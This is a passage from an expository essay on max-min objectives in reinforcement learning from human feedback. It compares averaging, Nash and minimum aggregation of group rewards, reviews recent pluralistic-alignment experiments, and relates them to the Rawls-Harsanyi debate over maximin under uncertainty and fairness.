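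In the earlier writing class example, with β still at 0.1, training only for the students who want bluntness leaves them with no gap and the other half with a gap of 0.98. The max-min policy gives each half a gap of 0.35. The students who had been ignored do much better, but every student now gets less than a policy made for their half would give. An equal-weight average of the two reward functions produces the same policy here, because the two halves' scores mirror each other.

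The connection between the minimum and the average is general. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, prove that when the objective includes a KL penalty, the max-min policy is also the best policy for some weighted average of the groups' rewards. It has the form

π*(y | x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y | x)^λ_k

where π_k is the best policy for group k, and the weights λ_k are nonnegative and sum to one. The policy multiplies the groups' own policies together after raising each to the power of its weight. If a developer already has a good policy for each group, this makes it possible to compute the weights and combine those policies without further reinforcement learning.

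With an average, the developer sets the weights in advance, whereas the minimum's weights depend on how the groups' interests conflict. The minimum uses whichever weights make the best achievable weighted average as low as possible. A group that does well under policies made for others may get a weight of zero. In the writing class, each half gets a weight of 0.5, and the weights would still be 0.5 if only one student in a hundred wanted bluntness. Supporters of the minimum can say this protects small groups, while critics can object that one student's wishes would count for as much as those of 99 others. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it concerns a method that doesn't separate the groups.

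Wang and colleagues also adjust each group's reward before taking the minimum, so that no group determines the result merely because its reward model gives low scores. It follows from the formula for the gap that a group's adjusted value minus the KL penalty equals the negative of its alignment gap. The adjusted max-min policy therefore minimizes the largest gap. MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum over the groups' average rewards without this adjustment, so its policy may leave a larger gap for a group whose reward model gives high scores.

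If the system knows which group a user belongs to, it could also give different answers to different groups. This could close the gap for everyone, with no need for a single compromise. A compromise is needed when one answer has to serve several people, as in the writing class, or when the system cannot tell who is asking.

### Average, geometric mean and minimum

The average, the Nash product and the minimum belong to one family of welfare functions, which are rules for turning several groups' values into a single measure of how good a policy is. For positive values V_i and weights w_i that sum to one, the family is

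W(π) = Σ_i w_i · V_i(π)^ρ / ρ, with Σ_i w_i · log V_i(π) when ρ = 0

Setting ρ to 1 gives the weighted average. At ρ = 0, maximising W means maximising the geometric mean, or equivalently the Nash product when the weights are equal. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the policy that maximises W approaches the max-min choice.

The parameter ρ controls how much extra weight a group gets for being badly off. A small improvement for group i raises W in proportion to w_i · V_i^(ρ−1). Under the average, this is w_i regardless of how the group is doing. Under the geometric mean, it is w_i / V_i, so a group with a value of 0.2 counts five times as much as an equally weighted group with a value of 1. With a very negative ρ, almost all the weight goes to the lowest group, as in each update of Algorithm 1.

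The choice can change the result. Suppose three policies give two groups the following invented values.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The average selects P, the geometric mean selects Q and the minimum selects R. Moving from Q to R gives the second group 0.09 more and the first group 0.35 less. The minimum would still select R over Q if the second group gained only 0.01, provided the first group did not fall below 0.36, the second group's level under Q. Someone can find P unfair without thinking R is better than Q, so an objection to neglecting a group does not by itself support the strict minimum.

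Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use this family for a different decision. They have an AI model predict the preferences of many simulated people, then choose which predictions to replace with true labels. They define a person's utility as the accuracy of the labels that represent them, and prove that if only one allocation of labels maximises the lowest utility, every sufficiently negative ρ selects it, whatever the weights. A developer who uses the minimum therefore can't give a particular group extra weight.

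In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the choice of ρ had small effects. With labels for 20% of comparisons and equal weights, lowering ρ from 1 to −5 raised the average utility of the worst-represented tenth of people by between 0.08 and 0.29 percentage points. They also trained policies on the resulting data. On two collections of simulated people, four settings of the welfare function gave results within 0.13 points of one another on each measure. These results concern the accuracy of predicted preferences, so they don't show how much the choice of ρ would matter when groups want incompatible answers from one policy.

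### Softer versions of the minimum

Algorithm 1 ignores every group except the lowest at each update. A developer can instead raise the lowest group's weight while still giving the others some influence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tests such a rule in a federated setting, where each group keeps its data private. A central server sends the policy's answers to the groups, and each group returns only its scores.

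Their rule keeps a running record h_g of how well the policy has served each group, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then calculates weights:

α_g = exp((1 − h_g) / T) / Σ_k exp((1 − h_k) / T), with T = 0.1

If two groups have records of 0.8 and 0.7, the group with 0.7 gets about 73% of the weight. A smaller T would move the rule closer to the strict minimum. The server combines the scores r_g of N groups as log((1/N) · Σ_g exp(α_g · r_g)). With many groups, each α_g · r_g is usually small, so the formula behaves much like a weighted average. When the groups' scores are similar, the server switches to a plain average.

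The task was to predict how people in different countries had answered 2,554 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, using Gemma-2B-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters. In one version, the model had to rank the possible answers to each question by popularity. Training used the Borda score, which gives more credit for placing the most popular answers correctly. Adaptive weights achieved an average score of 0.61 across countries, compared with 0.58 for the plain average and 0.53 for the minimum. For the worst-served country, however, the plain average did best, with 0.47 against 0.45 for adaptive weights and 0.44 for the minimum. (The discussion in the paper gives 0.61 as a worst-group score, but the results table lists it as the average.)

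Training on the minimum gave the lowest minimum, perhaps partly because the server took the lowest score separately for each question, whereas the evaluation averaged each country's scores first and then took the lowest average. As with the response-level and policy-level minimums compared earlier, training to raise one isn't necessarily the best way to raise the other.

A larger test came in the following year. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, applied a similar adaptive rule to three small language models, using the same international survey and a second survey that divides Americans into demographic groups. These are the Borda scores of the worst-served group on the ranking task:

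| Survey and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| International, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| International, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| International, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| American, Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| American, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| American, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The paper's headline claim that adaptive weights improve worst-group alignment by up to 28% over the average comes from the first row. The minimum also beat the average for the worst-served group in every row, and it beat adaptive weights in the last two. But its overall scores were lower. With Llama on the international survey, for example, the mean score across countries was 0.451 under the minimum, 0.526 under the plain average and 0.536 under adaptive weights.

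The advantage of the minimum over the average was less consistent when the models had to predict the full distribution of answers. On the international survey, the average gave a very slightly higher worst-country score than the minimum for Gemma (0.812 against 0.808) and Llama (0.802 against 0.801). The minimum did clearly better only for Qwen (0.786 against 0.706). Adaptive weights did best for all three models.

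Some of the gains also look smaller when compared with the models' scores before reinforcement learning. Llama's worst-country ranking score was 0.450 after supervised fine-tuning, and training on the minimum lowered it to 0.431. On the American survey, Gemma's worst-group score was 0.318 before reinforcement learning and at most 0.315 afterward under all three rules.

All these scores measure agreement with a separate model's predictions of what each group would answer, and Srewa and colleagues used those predictions for both training and evaluation. If the predictions misrepresent a group, a policy can score well for that group without matching what its members want. The model's task is also to describe opinions, and a single prediction close to several countries' answers can score well for all of them. In their 2025 paper, Srewa and colleagues suggest testing on preferences that conflict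 more sharply, where a gain for the worst-off group would be more likely to come at another group's expense.

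## Is maximin justified in the same way for uncertainty and for fairness?

The statistical guarantee for pessimism and the theorem behind MaxMin-RLHF don't settle why we should be so cautious or why the worst-off group should come first. Economists and philosophers debated both questions long before reward models existed. They use "maximin" (maximising the minimum) for both a rule for choosing under uncertainty and a principle for sharing benefits, but most arguments for one don't carry over to the other.

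### What each rule ranks

As a rule for choice, maximin ranks the options open to one person who doesn't know which state of the world is the actual one. It gives each option the value of its worst outcome:

value(a) = min over s of u(a, s)

Here u(a, s) is how good option a is for the chooser in state s. The rule selects the option with the highest worst-case value and uses no probabilities. Decision theorists intend it for uncertainty, where the chooser has no objective basis for estimating probabilities, as opposed to risk, where such a basis exists. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 work. Pessimism over a confidence set has the same form, with reward functions as the states and a policy's average reward as u(a, s).

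In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for someone who can narrow the probabilities down without settling on one set of them. The chooser keeps a set C of probability distributions and gives each option its lowest expected utility over that set:

value(a) = min over p in C of Σ_s p(s) · u(a, s)

If C contains every possible distribution, this is Wald's rule, and if C contains only one, it is ordinary expected utility. Suppose the developer thinks the chance that the short story's author wants bluntness is between 70% and 90%. The blunt comment's lowest expected score is then 0.7, which is higher than the mixed comment's 0.6. Wald's rule would still select the mixed comment.

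As a principle of fairness, maximin ranks distributions of benefits among people:

welfare(d) = min over i of u(d, i)

where u(d, i) is how well off person i is under distribution d. Gustafsson credits the economist Amartya Sen, to whom Chakraborty and colleagues appeal for their egalitarian rule, with the first exact statement, in 1970. One distribution is at least as good as another if and only if its worst-off person is at least as well off as the worst-off person in the other. The two need not be the same individual.

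The best-known version is John Rawls's difference principle. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) holds that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the least advantaged. Rawls applies this to a society's major institutions, such as its constitution and markets. As Gustafsson explains, Rawls gives priority to equal basic liberties and fair opportunity, and he measures who is worst off by primary goods, such as income and rights, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Extending the principle to a language model's answers, or to a comment on a short story, would take a separate argument.

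In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the maximin criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for uncertainty "two very different things" and tries to justify the first without relying on the second. According to Laden's encyclopedia entry *Maximin Principle*, Rawls rejected the name "maximin" for the difference principle because people tended to confuse the principle with the rule for choice under uncertainty, although the title of his 1974 article uses the word.

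### Choosing a society without knowing one's place in it

Much of the confusion comes from a thought experiment that turns a question about fairness into a question about uncertainty. In Rawls's "original position", people behind a "veil of ignorance" choose the principles that will govern their society. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or values, or even which generation they belong to. Each wants to advance their own interests and is indifferent to everyone else's. Rawls argues that whatever they agree to is fair because nobody can tailor the principles to their own case.

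Behind the veil, each position in society is a state the chooser might end up in. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, compares an individual's choice with a social one. The individual can keep a dull but stable job worth 4 units of utility or leave for a start-up with a 20% chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. In the social choice, Policy X distributes the start-up's outcomes across the population in the same proportions, and Policy Y gives everybody 4.

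The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and Policy X has an average utility of 4.01, so someone who goes by averages slightly prefers each to its alternative. Maximin selects the stable job and Policy Y instead. A person behind the veil who used Wald's rule would also select Policy Y, because the worst position she might occupy is that of the worst-off person. The maximin rules for uncertainty and for fairness therefore rank societies identically from behind the veil. This doesn't yet justify either rule. One would still need to show that the chooser ought to be so cautious, and that we can learn what is fair from her choice.

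### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in the 1950s to reach the opposite conclusion. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, asks the reader to imagine living in New York with two job offers, one tedious and badly paid in New York and one excellent in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, a bad job in New York and death on the way to Chicago, so it selects New York however unlikely a crash is and however good the Chicago job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi grants that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argues that it does so only where maximising expected utility would lead to much the same choices.

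The example counts less against maximin where something makes the worst case more likely. Laden notes that maximin is more clearly rational in zero-sum games, where a rational opponent gains whatever the player loses. Overoptimization is somewhat similar, because training searches for responses that a reward model overrates. A developer may therefore have a reason for pessimism that an airline passenger lacks. But this is a reason to distrust the scores, and it wouldn't apply to groups whose reward models were accurate.

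Harsanyi uses separate examples to argue against the difference principle. In one, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months from treatment. Harsanyi says the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. That conclusion depends on identifying the worst-off person before treatment. If we instead compare outcomes from then on, one patient dies of pneumonia either way, so the minimum is the same. The usual tie-breaking rule, which looks next at the second-worst-off person, would then favour treating the healthier patient.

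Another of his examples avoids this problem. An expensive treatment could slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would deprive many brilliant people of higher education. If that person is worst off under both options, the difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many students lose out.

His alternative keeps the ignorance and changes the decision rule. Someone makes a moral judgement about a society, he proposes, when they choose as if they had the same chance, 1/n, of being any of its n members. A rational chooser then maximises expected utility, which works out as

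(1/n) · u₁ + (1/n) · u₂ + … + (1/n) · u_n

This is the average utility of the society's members, so self-interest behind the veil leads to utilitarianism. Harsanyi gives two interpretations of the 1/n. It can be a probability, on the principle that someone with no information should treat all possibilities as equally likely. It can also express a moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight. The second interpretation involves no estimate, so even in this formula a number that looks like a probability may express whose interests count.

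He also denies that Rawls can avoid probabilities. If a person chooses between winning $100 if a candidate wins an election and winning $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows whether they think the candidate's chance is above or below one half. He argues that someone who uses maximin likewise acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and that nothing justifies being that sure of ending up at the bottom of society.

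### Rawls's reasons for resisting

According to Gustafsson, Rawls argues that people behind the veil of ignorance should ignore probabilities that have no basis in particular facts. The veil is meant to hide each person's place, and assigning a probability of 1/n to every place would be an attempt to estimate it.

Missing probabilities are the first of three conditions under which Rawls thinks maximin suits the original position. According to Buchak, the other two are that the parties care little about gains above what they can guarantee themselves, and that the worst outcomes of the alternatives fall far below that guaranteed level. Harsanyi's job-seeker meets neither of the first two conditions, because he knows that crashes are rare and badly wants the better job. Rawls can therefore reject maximin for the job-seeker's choice and keep it for choosing a constitution. But the conditions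 also support Harsanyi's suspicion, because if extra gains hardly matter and losses are disastrous, expected utility will usually recommend the guaranteed option too.

Laden describes three further defences. The first is that caution could be rational because the choice is final and the stakes are very high. The second is that aversion to unknown probabilities is easier to defend than aversion to known risks. The third treats the original position as a game whose players look for an equilibrium. Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, argues that critics have misunderstood what the parties want to guarantee. He says that it is not a minimum level of primary goods and that the difference principle does not supply it.

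These defences may matter less for the difference principle than they seem to. According to Laden, Rawls uses the maximin rule in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) only to support his first principle, which guarantees adequate liberties to everyone. If so, the rule for uncertainty does not support the difference principle, the part of his theory that most resembles a max-min objective over groups.

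The difference principle then has to rest on what people can reasonably ask of one another. Rawls argues that people who regard themselves as equals have no reason to accept a lasting loss merely because it increases the total enjoyed by everyone. Buchak reports his related argument that utilitarianism makes an extreme psychological demand, because it can require the worst off to accept less so that people who are already ahead can have more. The difference principle also leaves some people with less than they could have had, but they are the more fortunate. This argument doesn't depend on uncertainty, so it would apply just as well to people who knew exactly who they were.

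Buchak accepts that the worst off need a stronger justification than others, but she doubts that they are the only ones who need one. The better off might easily accept 10 units less so that the worse off can have 20 more, and might even accept 20 less so that the worse off can have 10 more. But she thinks they could reasonably object to giving up 2,000 units so that the worse off can have 10 more, which a strict maximin rule would require as long as the better off didn't become the worst off.

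### Would self-interested people choose the difference principle?

Gustafsson argues that people behind the veil would reject the difference principle even if Rawls is right that they can't estimate their chances of being any particular person. Chance also affects what happens to people after the veil lifts, and those risks can have objective probabilities. He considers societies of two people, Alice and Bob, who have to choose between two basic structures:

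| Case | Structure A | Structure B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An even chance of 5 for Alice and 1 for Bob, or 1 for Alice and 5 for Bob | 2 for each |
| 2 | A 99% chance of 101 for each and a 1% chance of 1 for each | 2 for Alice and 3 for Bob |

Suppose we apply the difference principle to how well off the worst-off person is once the outcome of chance is known. In the first case, A always leaves someone with 1, so the principle selects B. Yet each person's expected outcome is 3 under A and only 2 under B, and they can work this out without knowing which of them they are.

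The second case tests a stricter version that looks at the worst-off person in the worst possible outcome. It selects B, where that person gets 2, over A, where that person gets 1. But A treats Alice and Bob identically whatever happens, and gives each an expected 100. A carries a small risk, but the two of them share it, so A isn't unfair. Gustafsson writes that preferring B in the name of justice confuses justice with risk aversion.

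Rawls favoured a version that compares people's expectations, which selects A in both cases. Gustafsson's third case is about that version. Society can give Alice and Bob 4 each, or it can accept a gamble with equal chances of 9 for Alice and 1 for Bob, or the reverse. After the gamble, it can still switch to giving them 3 each. The gamble gives each of them an expected 5, so this version selects it. Once the outcome is known, one of them faces 1 and the other 9, so it selects the switch, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 4.

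If society foresees the switch, it will take the 4 at the start, even though accepting the gamble and keeping to it would have given each person an expected 5. A version that held society to its original plan would avoid this problem, but it would have to treat one moment as the starting point, and Gustafsson argues that people behind the veil could only choose that moment arbitrarily.

Gustafsson's argument requires only that people prefer some even gamble between a good and a bad result to a guaranteed result in between, so the exact numbers don't matter much. One way to avoid the argument is to be so cautious that you refuse every such gamble. But that would mean applying maximin to known risks, which Gustafsson points out Rawls himself thought irrational.

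Gustafsson discusses a more serious objection from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. In the first case, A always leaves one person with 5 and the other with 1, so an egalitarian who knew how chance would turn out would choose B either way. The objection is that an egalitarian should therefore choose B without knowing. Gustafsson replies that people in the original position are not egalitarians but pursue their own interests, and that the veil is supposed to supply the fairness. This seems right as an account of Rawls's method, but it limits the conclusion, because someone who thinks the worst off have a special claim on others, whatever people would choose behind a veil, can accept Gustafsson's argument and keep the principle.

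### Who bears the loss

Rawls has another objection to averaging. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he charges that classical utilitarianism applies one person's principle of choice to a whole society and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons, which philosophers call the separateness of persons.

In the short-story example, suppose the developer is 80% confident that the author wants bluntness. A blunt comment then has an expected score of 0.8 for her, against 0.6 for the mixed one. If the guess is wrong, the comment scores 0 for her, but she would have benefited had it been right, and she might happily have taken that chance. Now suppose that 80% of a writing class wants bluntness. The blunt comment's average score is again 0.8, but it scores 0 for the other 20% of the students, who never stood to gain from it. Their classmates' satisfaction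 doesn't make up for their loss, and only those students could have agreed to it.

Expected value can therefore be a good guide for the author even if the class should not be judged by its average. The separateness of persons does not by itself justify maximizing the minimum for the class, since any single comment will disappoint someone and each student's loss is as separate as any other's. Harsanyi similarly says that sacrificing one person's important need to another's trivial one also treats the first person as a mere means.

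The same consideration counts against deriving the difference principle from caution behind the veil of ignorance. Like Harsanyi's derivation, this one treats other people's lives as outcomes that one chooser might experience. Buchak acknowledges that this worry arises for any theory that bases distributive ethics on individual choices between gambles.

### The best case for a connection

Buchak nevertheless offers the most careful argument that the two rules are related. She starts from a theory of rational choice in which people may differ in how much weight they give to bad outcomes. A risk function r(p) gives the weight of a benefit that the chooser receives with probability p. With r(p) = p², the start-up from her earlier example has the value

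1 + 0.64 · 3 + 0.09 · 2 + 0.0001 · 1 ≈ 3.10

The first unit is certain, so it counts in full. The chooser has an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, so those 3 units are weighted by 0.8² = 0.64, and larger gains are weighted in the same way up to the best outcome. The total is below 4, so this person keeps the stable job. Applied to Policy X, the same calculation gives the worst-off 20% of the population 36% of the weight and the best-off 1% almost none. Maximin is the extreme case, giving no weight to benefits that are uncertain or don't reach everyone.

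Reasonable people have different attitudes to risk, so the argument needs a way to choose one for the original position. Buchak bases the choice on how we should decide on behalf of others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether it is a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would relieve a pulled muscle a little. You might gamble on heat for yourself, but she thinks you should give him ice unless you know that he would take the risk. Her general principle is that when you choose for other people, you should use their own attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable one.

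If everyone behind the veil has this cautious attitude, they will choose a society that gives some weight to everybody and extra weight to the worse off. This priority is milder than the difference principle because Buchak regards complete caution as unreasonable, like never driving for fear of an accident. She assumes without argument that the parties give themselves an equal chance of being each person and can compare different people's utilities, two points on which Rawls and Harsanyi disagree. She also leaves open exactly how cautious a reasonable person can be, so her argument doesn't determine how much extra weight the worse off should get.

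She answers the worry about separate persons by saying that people may take more risk than the default with their own lives, but a society may not impose more inequality than the default allows. This fits a finding by Eric Nord that she cites. People judging distributions of health outcomes counted the worst off about five times as heavily as the best off, but most were not similarly cautious about risks to themselves.

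Buchak doesn't discuss reward models, but her principle suggests a reason for pessimism that the statistical proofs don't provide. A developer who trains a model for the author is choosing for someone else, and if the developer doesn't know her attitude to risk, they should probably lean towards the mixed comment over the gamble on verse. That reason no longer applies once she asks for verse, but in the writing class, the students who want bluntness can't waive the claims of those who want encouragement.

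The connection also depends on the veil of ignorance. A developer with accurate reward models for both halves of the class already knows who would gain and who would lose from each comment. If we apply Buchak's argument here, the developer would have to justify choosing as if from behind the veil, and uncertainty about the reward models can't provide that justification.

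## Which tests tell the two readings apart?

A developer who uses a max-min objective has to know which reading applies, because caution about one person's values and priority for the worst-off group need different justifications. The formula doesn't show which one applies, but the two readings have different implications when parts of the problem change, such as how much the developer knows or where the reward functions set their zero points. The short-story example shows this. Its options were a blunt comment A, which scored 1 under R₁ and 0 under R₂; a mixed comment B, which scored 0.6 under both; and an encouraging comment C, which scored 0 under R₁ and 1 under R₂.

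### What more evidence would change

Suppose the developer can ask the author whether she wants bluntness or encouragement. Without asking, the developer can guarantee her a score of at most 0.6, by choosing B. After asking, the developer can choose A or C to match her answer, which raises her guaranteed score by 0.4, to 1, whichever answer she gives.

In the writing class, the developer already knows what both halves want, so learning more would leave each half at 0.6 as long as everyone reads the same comment. Only new options would help, such as a separate comment for each student. If perfect knowledge would remove a loss, the loss comes from uncertainty; otherwise, it comes from conflict between people.

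Asking the person questions is therefore a natural next step on the epistemic reading. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies a simulated robot whose designer writes a reward function for dirt and grass but forgets that lava exists. The method treats her reward function as evidence of what she wants. Any reward function that would have led to similar behaviour in the training environment remains a candidate, including some that penalise lava. The robot takes the route with the best worst-case reward over a sample of candidates, so it tends to avoid lava. It would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key to solving such problems. One answer about gold would make the robot's caution unnecessary without leaving anyone worse off.

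The same test can correct a misleading label. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies how to share scarce resources, such as blood sugar monitors, among groups of patients. It calls max-min a "robust objective", which suggests protection against error. But it assumes that the planner already knows how patients respond to the monitors, so the purpose of the minimum is fairness between groups, not protection against error about those responses.

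Real feedback rarely shows whether a disagreement reflects uncertainty or conflict. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines disagreements over the line between hateful and merely offensive posts, in a dataset where three annotators judged each post. The paper acknowledges that three annotators are too few to distinguish different thresholds from noise, since a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post. Even if three people with identical standards chose between two labels, they would split on 27% of posts if each independently misread one in ten. Asking the same people again would help, because a misreading should often disappear on the second attempt, while a difference in values should persist.

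Each group's reward model contains estimation error, so more evidence will usually reduce the spread between groups. The remaining spread comes from real disagreement and any error built into the reward model's features.

### What the weights measure

Now put 90% of the weight on R₁. Averaging now selects A, which scores 0.9 against 0.6 for B, while max-min still selects B.

For the author, 90% is the developer's confidence that she wants bluntness. Max-min ignores that figure, which lowers her expected score by 0.3 but protects her against a one-in-ten chance of getting nothing. A developer who trusts the figure has to explain why that protection justifies the lower expected score. In the class, 90% is the share of students who want bluntness, and max-min protects the other tenth by ignoring that share.

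On the epistemic reading, a developer can be cautious and still use the probabilities. Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious score by imagining an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but pays a cost for doing so. With probability p_i on reward function i, the score of a response is

r̃ = −τ · log Σ_i p_i · exp(−r_i / τ)

where a smaller τ means more caution. (They write β for τ and by default tie it to the weight of the KL penalty.) As τ grows, the score approaches the average, and as τ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, A beats B as long as τ is above about 0.29. At the limit the probabilities drop out altogether. Hahami and colleagues note that the minimum "discards all distributional information beyond the minimum", and use this to explain why it can do worse than the mean when an ensemble is small or its members are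 correlated.

The probability that feedback comes from a group is easily confused with how much that group matters. Chakraborty and colleagues define η as this probability, then suggest thinking of it as the group's "relative importance". We can establish the probability by counting comparisons, but deciding how much a group matters requires a moral judgement. Zhong and colleagues keep the two apart by weighting all parties equally and describing this as a modelling and normative choice.

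The minimum also has weights of its own. Since the lowest value always equals the lowest weighted average, max-min can be written with weights λ_i that are nonnegative and sum to one:

max over π of min over λ of Σ_i λ_i · V_i(π) = min over λ of max over π of Σ_i λ_i · V_i(π)

Wang and colleagues use Sion's minimax theorem to justify swapping the maximum and the minimum. The theorem applies because their objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. If R₁ has weight λ in the short-story example, the best option's weighted average is the largest of λ, 0.6 and 1 − λ. This is lowest, at 0.6, for any λ from 0.4 to 0.6. With a KL penalty and a starting model that treats A and C alike, 0.5 is the only λ that gives the minimum.

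In the author's case, statisticians would call these weights a least favourable prior, meaning the probabilities that make her best expected score as low as possible. Someone who believed them could choose B by maximising that score. The developer needn't believe them, but a developer who is 90% sure of R₁ and still follows max-min is acting as if they were at most 60% sure. This is a milder distortion than Harsanyi alleged when he charged that maximin treats the worst outcome as almost certain.

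In the class, the same numbers are welfare weights. They give how much a benefit to each half counts, relative to the other, in the average that the chosen policy maximises. They are not probabilities or shares of the students. With the KL penalty included, they also measure how tightly each half's interests constrain the result. If a half's weight is 0.5, a tiny increase in all of its scores raises the best achievable minimum by half as much.

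### Which reward functions can leave the set

A hypothesis should leave the set once the evidence makes it implausible. Suppose the developer starts by giving R₁ and R₂ equal probability and drops any hypothesis that falls below 5%. The developer then asks the author to choose between blunt and encouraging comments on several other stories. If the scores are the same for each story, the Bradley-Terry model implies that she will choose bluntness about 73% of the time under R₁ and 27% under R₂. Each blunt choice therefore multiplies the odds in favour of R₁ by about 2.7. After two blunt choices, R₂ has a probability of 12%, and max-min still selects B. After three, R₂ has a probability of 4.7%, so the developer drops it and max-min switches to A.

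Three students in a row who choose bluntness may show that most of the class wants it, but not that a student who wants encouragement is wrong about her own preference. R₂ would still describe her correctly even if she were the only such student in a hundred. The developer could remove R₂ after finding that it describes nobody in the class, or because of an argument that certain wishes shouldn't count. Zhong and colleagues accordingly take as given the list of parties and which of their preferences are admissible. Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering algorithm assigns people to groups, but the developer has to specify the number of groups.

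That number matters because a group's average can hide differences within it. Suppose B averages 0.6 for one half of the class, with equal numbers of students at 0.9 and 0.3. The minimum is 0.6 if the developer treats them as one group but 0.3 if the developer treats them as two, and another comment may then have a higher minimum. More comparisons can reveal the difference, but the developer still has to decide whether it justifies protecting the students at 0.3 as a separate group.

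A small group can remain in the set even when its reward model is poor. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment from MaxMin-RLHF with minorities of 1% to 20% of the population. The smaller the minority, the less data there was for its reward model and the worse the reviews scored by its standards. The reviews scored about equally well by both groups' standards only when the minority's share was about 20%.

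A developer could discard a badly fitted member of an ensemble, but discarding the minority's reward model for the same fault would leave the minority unprotected. Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn common features from everyone's comparisons and give each group its own weights on those features. This improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, though the method relies on the groups sharing some preferences.

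### Minimum first or average first

As noted earlier, the minimum can apply to each response or to a whole policy's averages:

E[min over i of r_i] or min over i of E[r_i]

Suppose the assistant posts a blunt comment on one story and an encouraging comment on another, and the two stories are equally likely to come up.

| Story | Comment | R₁ | R₂ | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
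| 2 | Encouraging | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Taking the minimum first gives 0, and averaging first gives 0.5. The first value can never exceed the second, because a response's lowest score is at most the score that any one reward function gives it.

If one author wrote both stories and the same guess is right about her both times, she gets 1 for one comment and 0 for the other, so her average is 0.5 whichever guess is right. Her average could be 0 only if R₂ were right about the first story and R₁ about the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this kind of minimum more conservative because the worst case can come from a different reward function at each step of the robot's route.

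The extra caution can leave her worse off under every hypothesis. Suppose the mixed comment scored only 0.4 under both reward functions. Taking the minimum for each response would still select it for both stories, since 0.4 is better than 0. The policy in the table would give her an average of 0.5 whether R₁ or R₂ is right, which is 0.1 more.

There are still good reasons to take the minimum for each response. Reward models in an ensemble may be wrong about different responses, and the guarantee behind Coste and colleagues' per-response rule allows for that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found in their experiments that taking the minimum at each step was substantially more robust than taking it over a whole route. They suspect this is because the robot has only a sample of the candidate reward functions. With a whole-route minimum, a single sampled function must penalise every dangerous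 kind of ground to expose all the dangers, whereas the step-by-step minimum can use a different function for each kind.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose there are two kinds of dangerous ground, and each sampled function has an independent one-in-ten chance of penalising each kind. In a sample of 20, there is a 77% chance that both kinds are penalised somewhere in the sample, but only an 18% chance that any single function penalises both. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2023 follow-up, still lists both ways of taking the worst case.

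For the class, averaging first, as MaxMin-RLHF does, allows each half to get the comment it wants on one story and a useless one on the other. This seems fair if the same students read both comments and a good one makes up for a bad one. Taking the minimum for each response doesn't let good comments make up for bad ones, which makes more sense if a single bad comment could do lasting harm, for example by making a student give up the course. A developer might then defend the mixed comment even at 0.4, though if the reward functions measured that harm properly, the worst comments would already have much lower scores.

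The developer therefore has to defend the placement of the minimum on different grounds under each reading. The defence depends on whether the same reward function is right about every response when the uncertainty is about one person's values, and on whether later benefits can compensate the people who lost earlier when the minimum is taken over groups.

### Where zero lies

Adding 1 to every score under R₁ changes no predicted choice, but it moves max-min's selection from B to C.

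| Option | R₁ + 1 | R₂ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B (mixed) | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C (encouraging) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An equal-weight average still selects B, because every option's average rises by 0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues call a minimum over reward models with different constants "meaningless" because the constants can change which option it selects.

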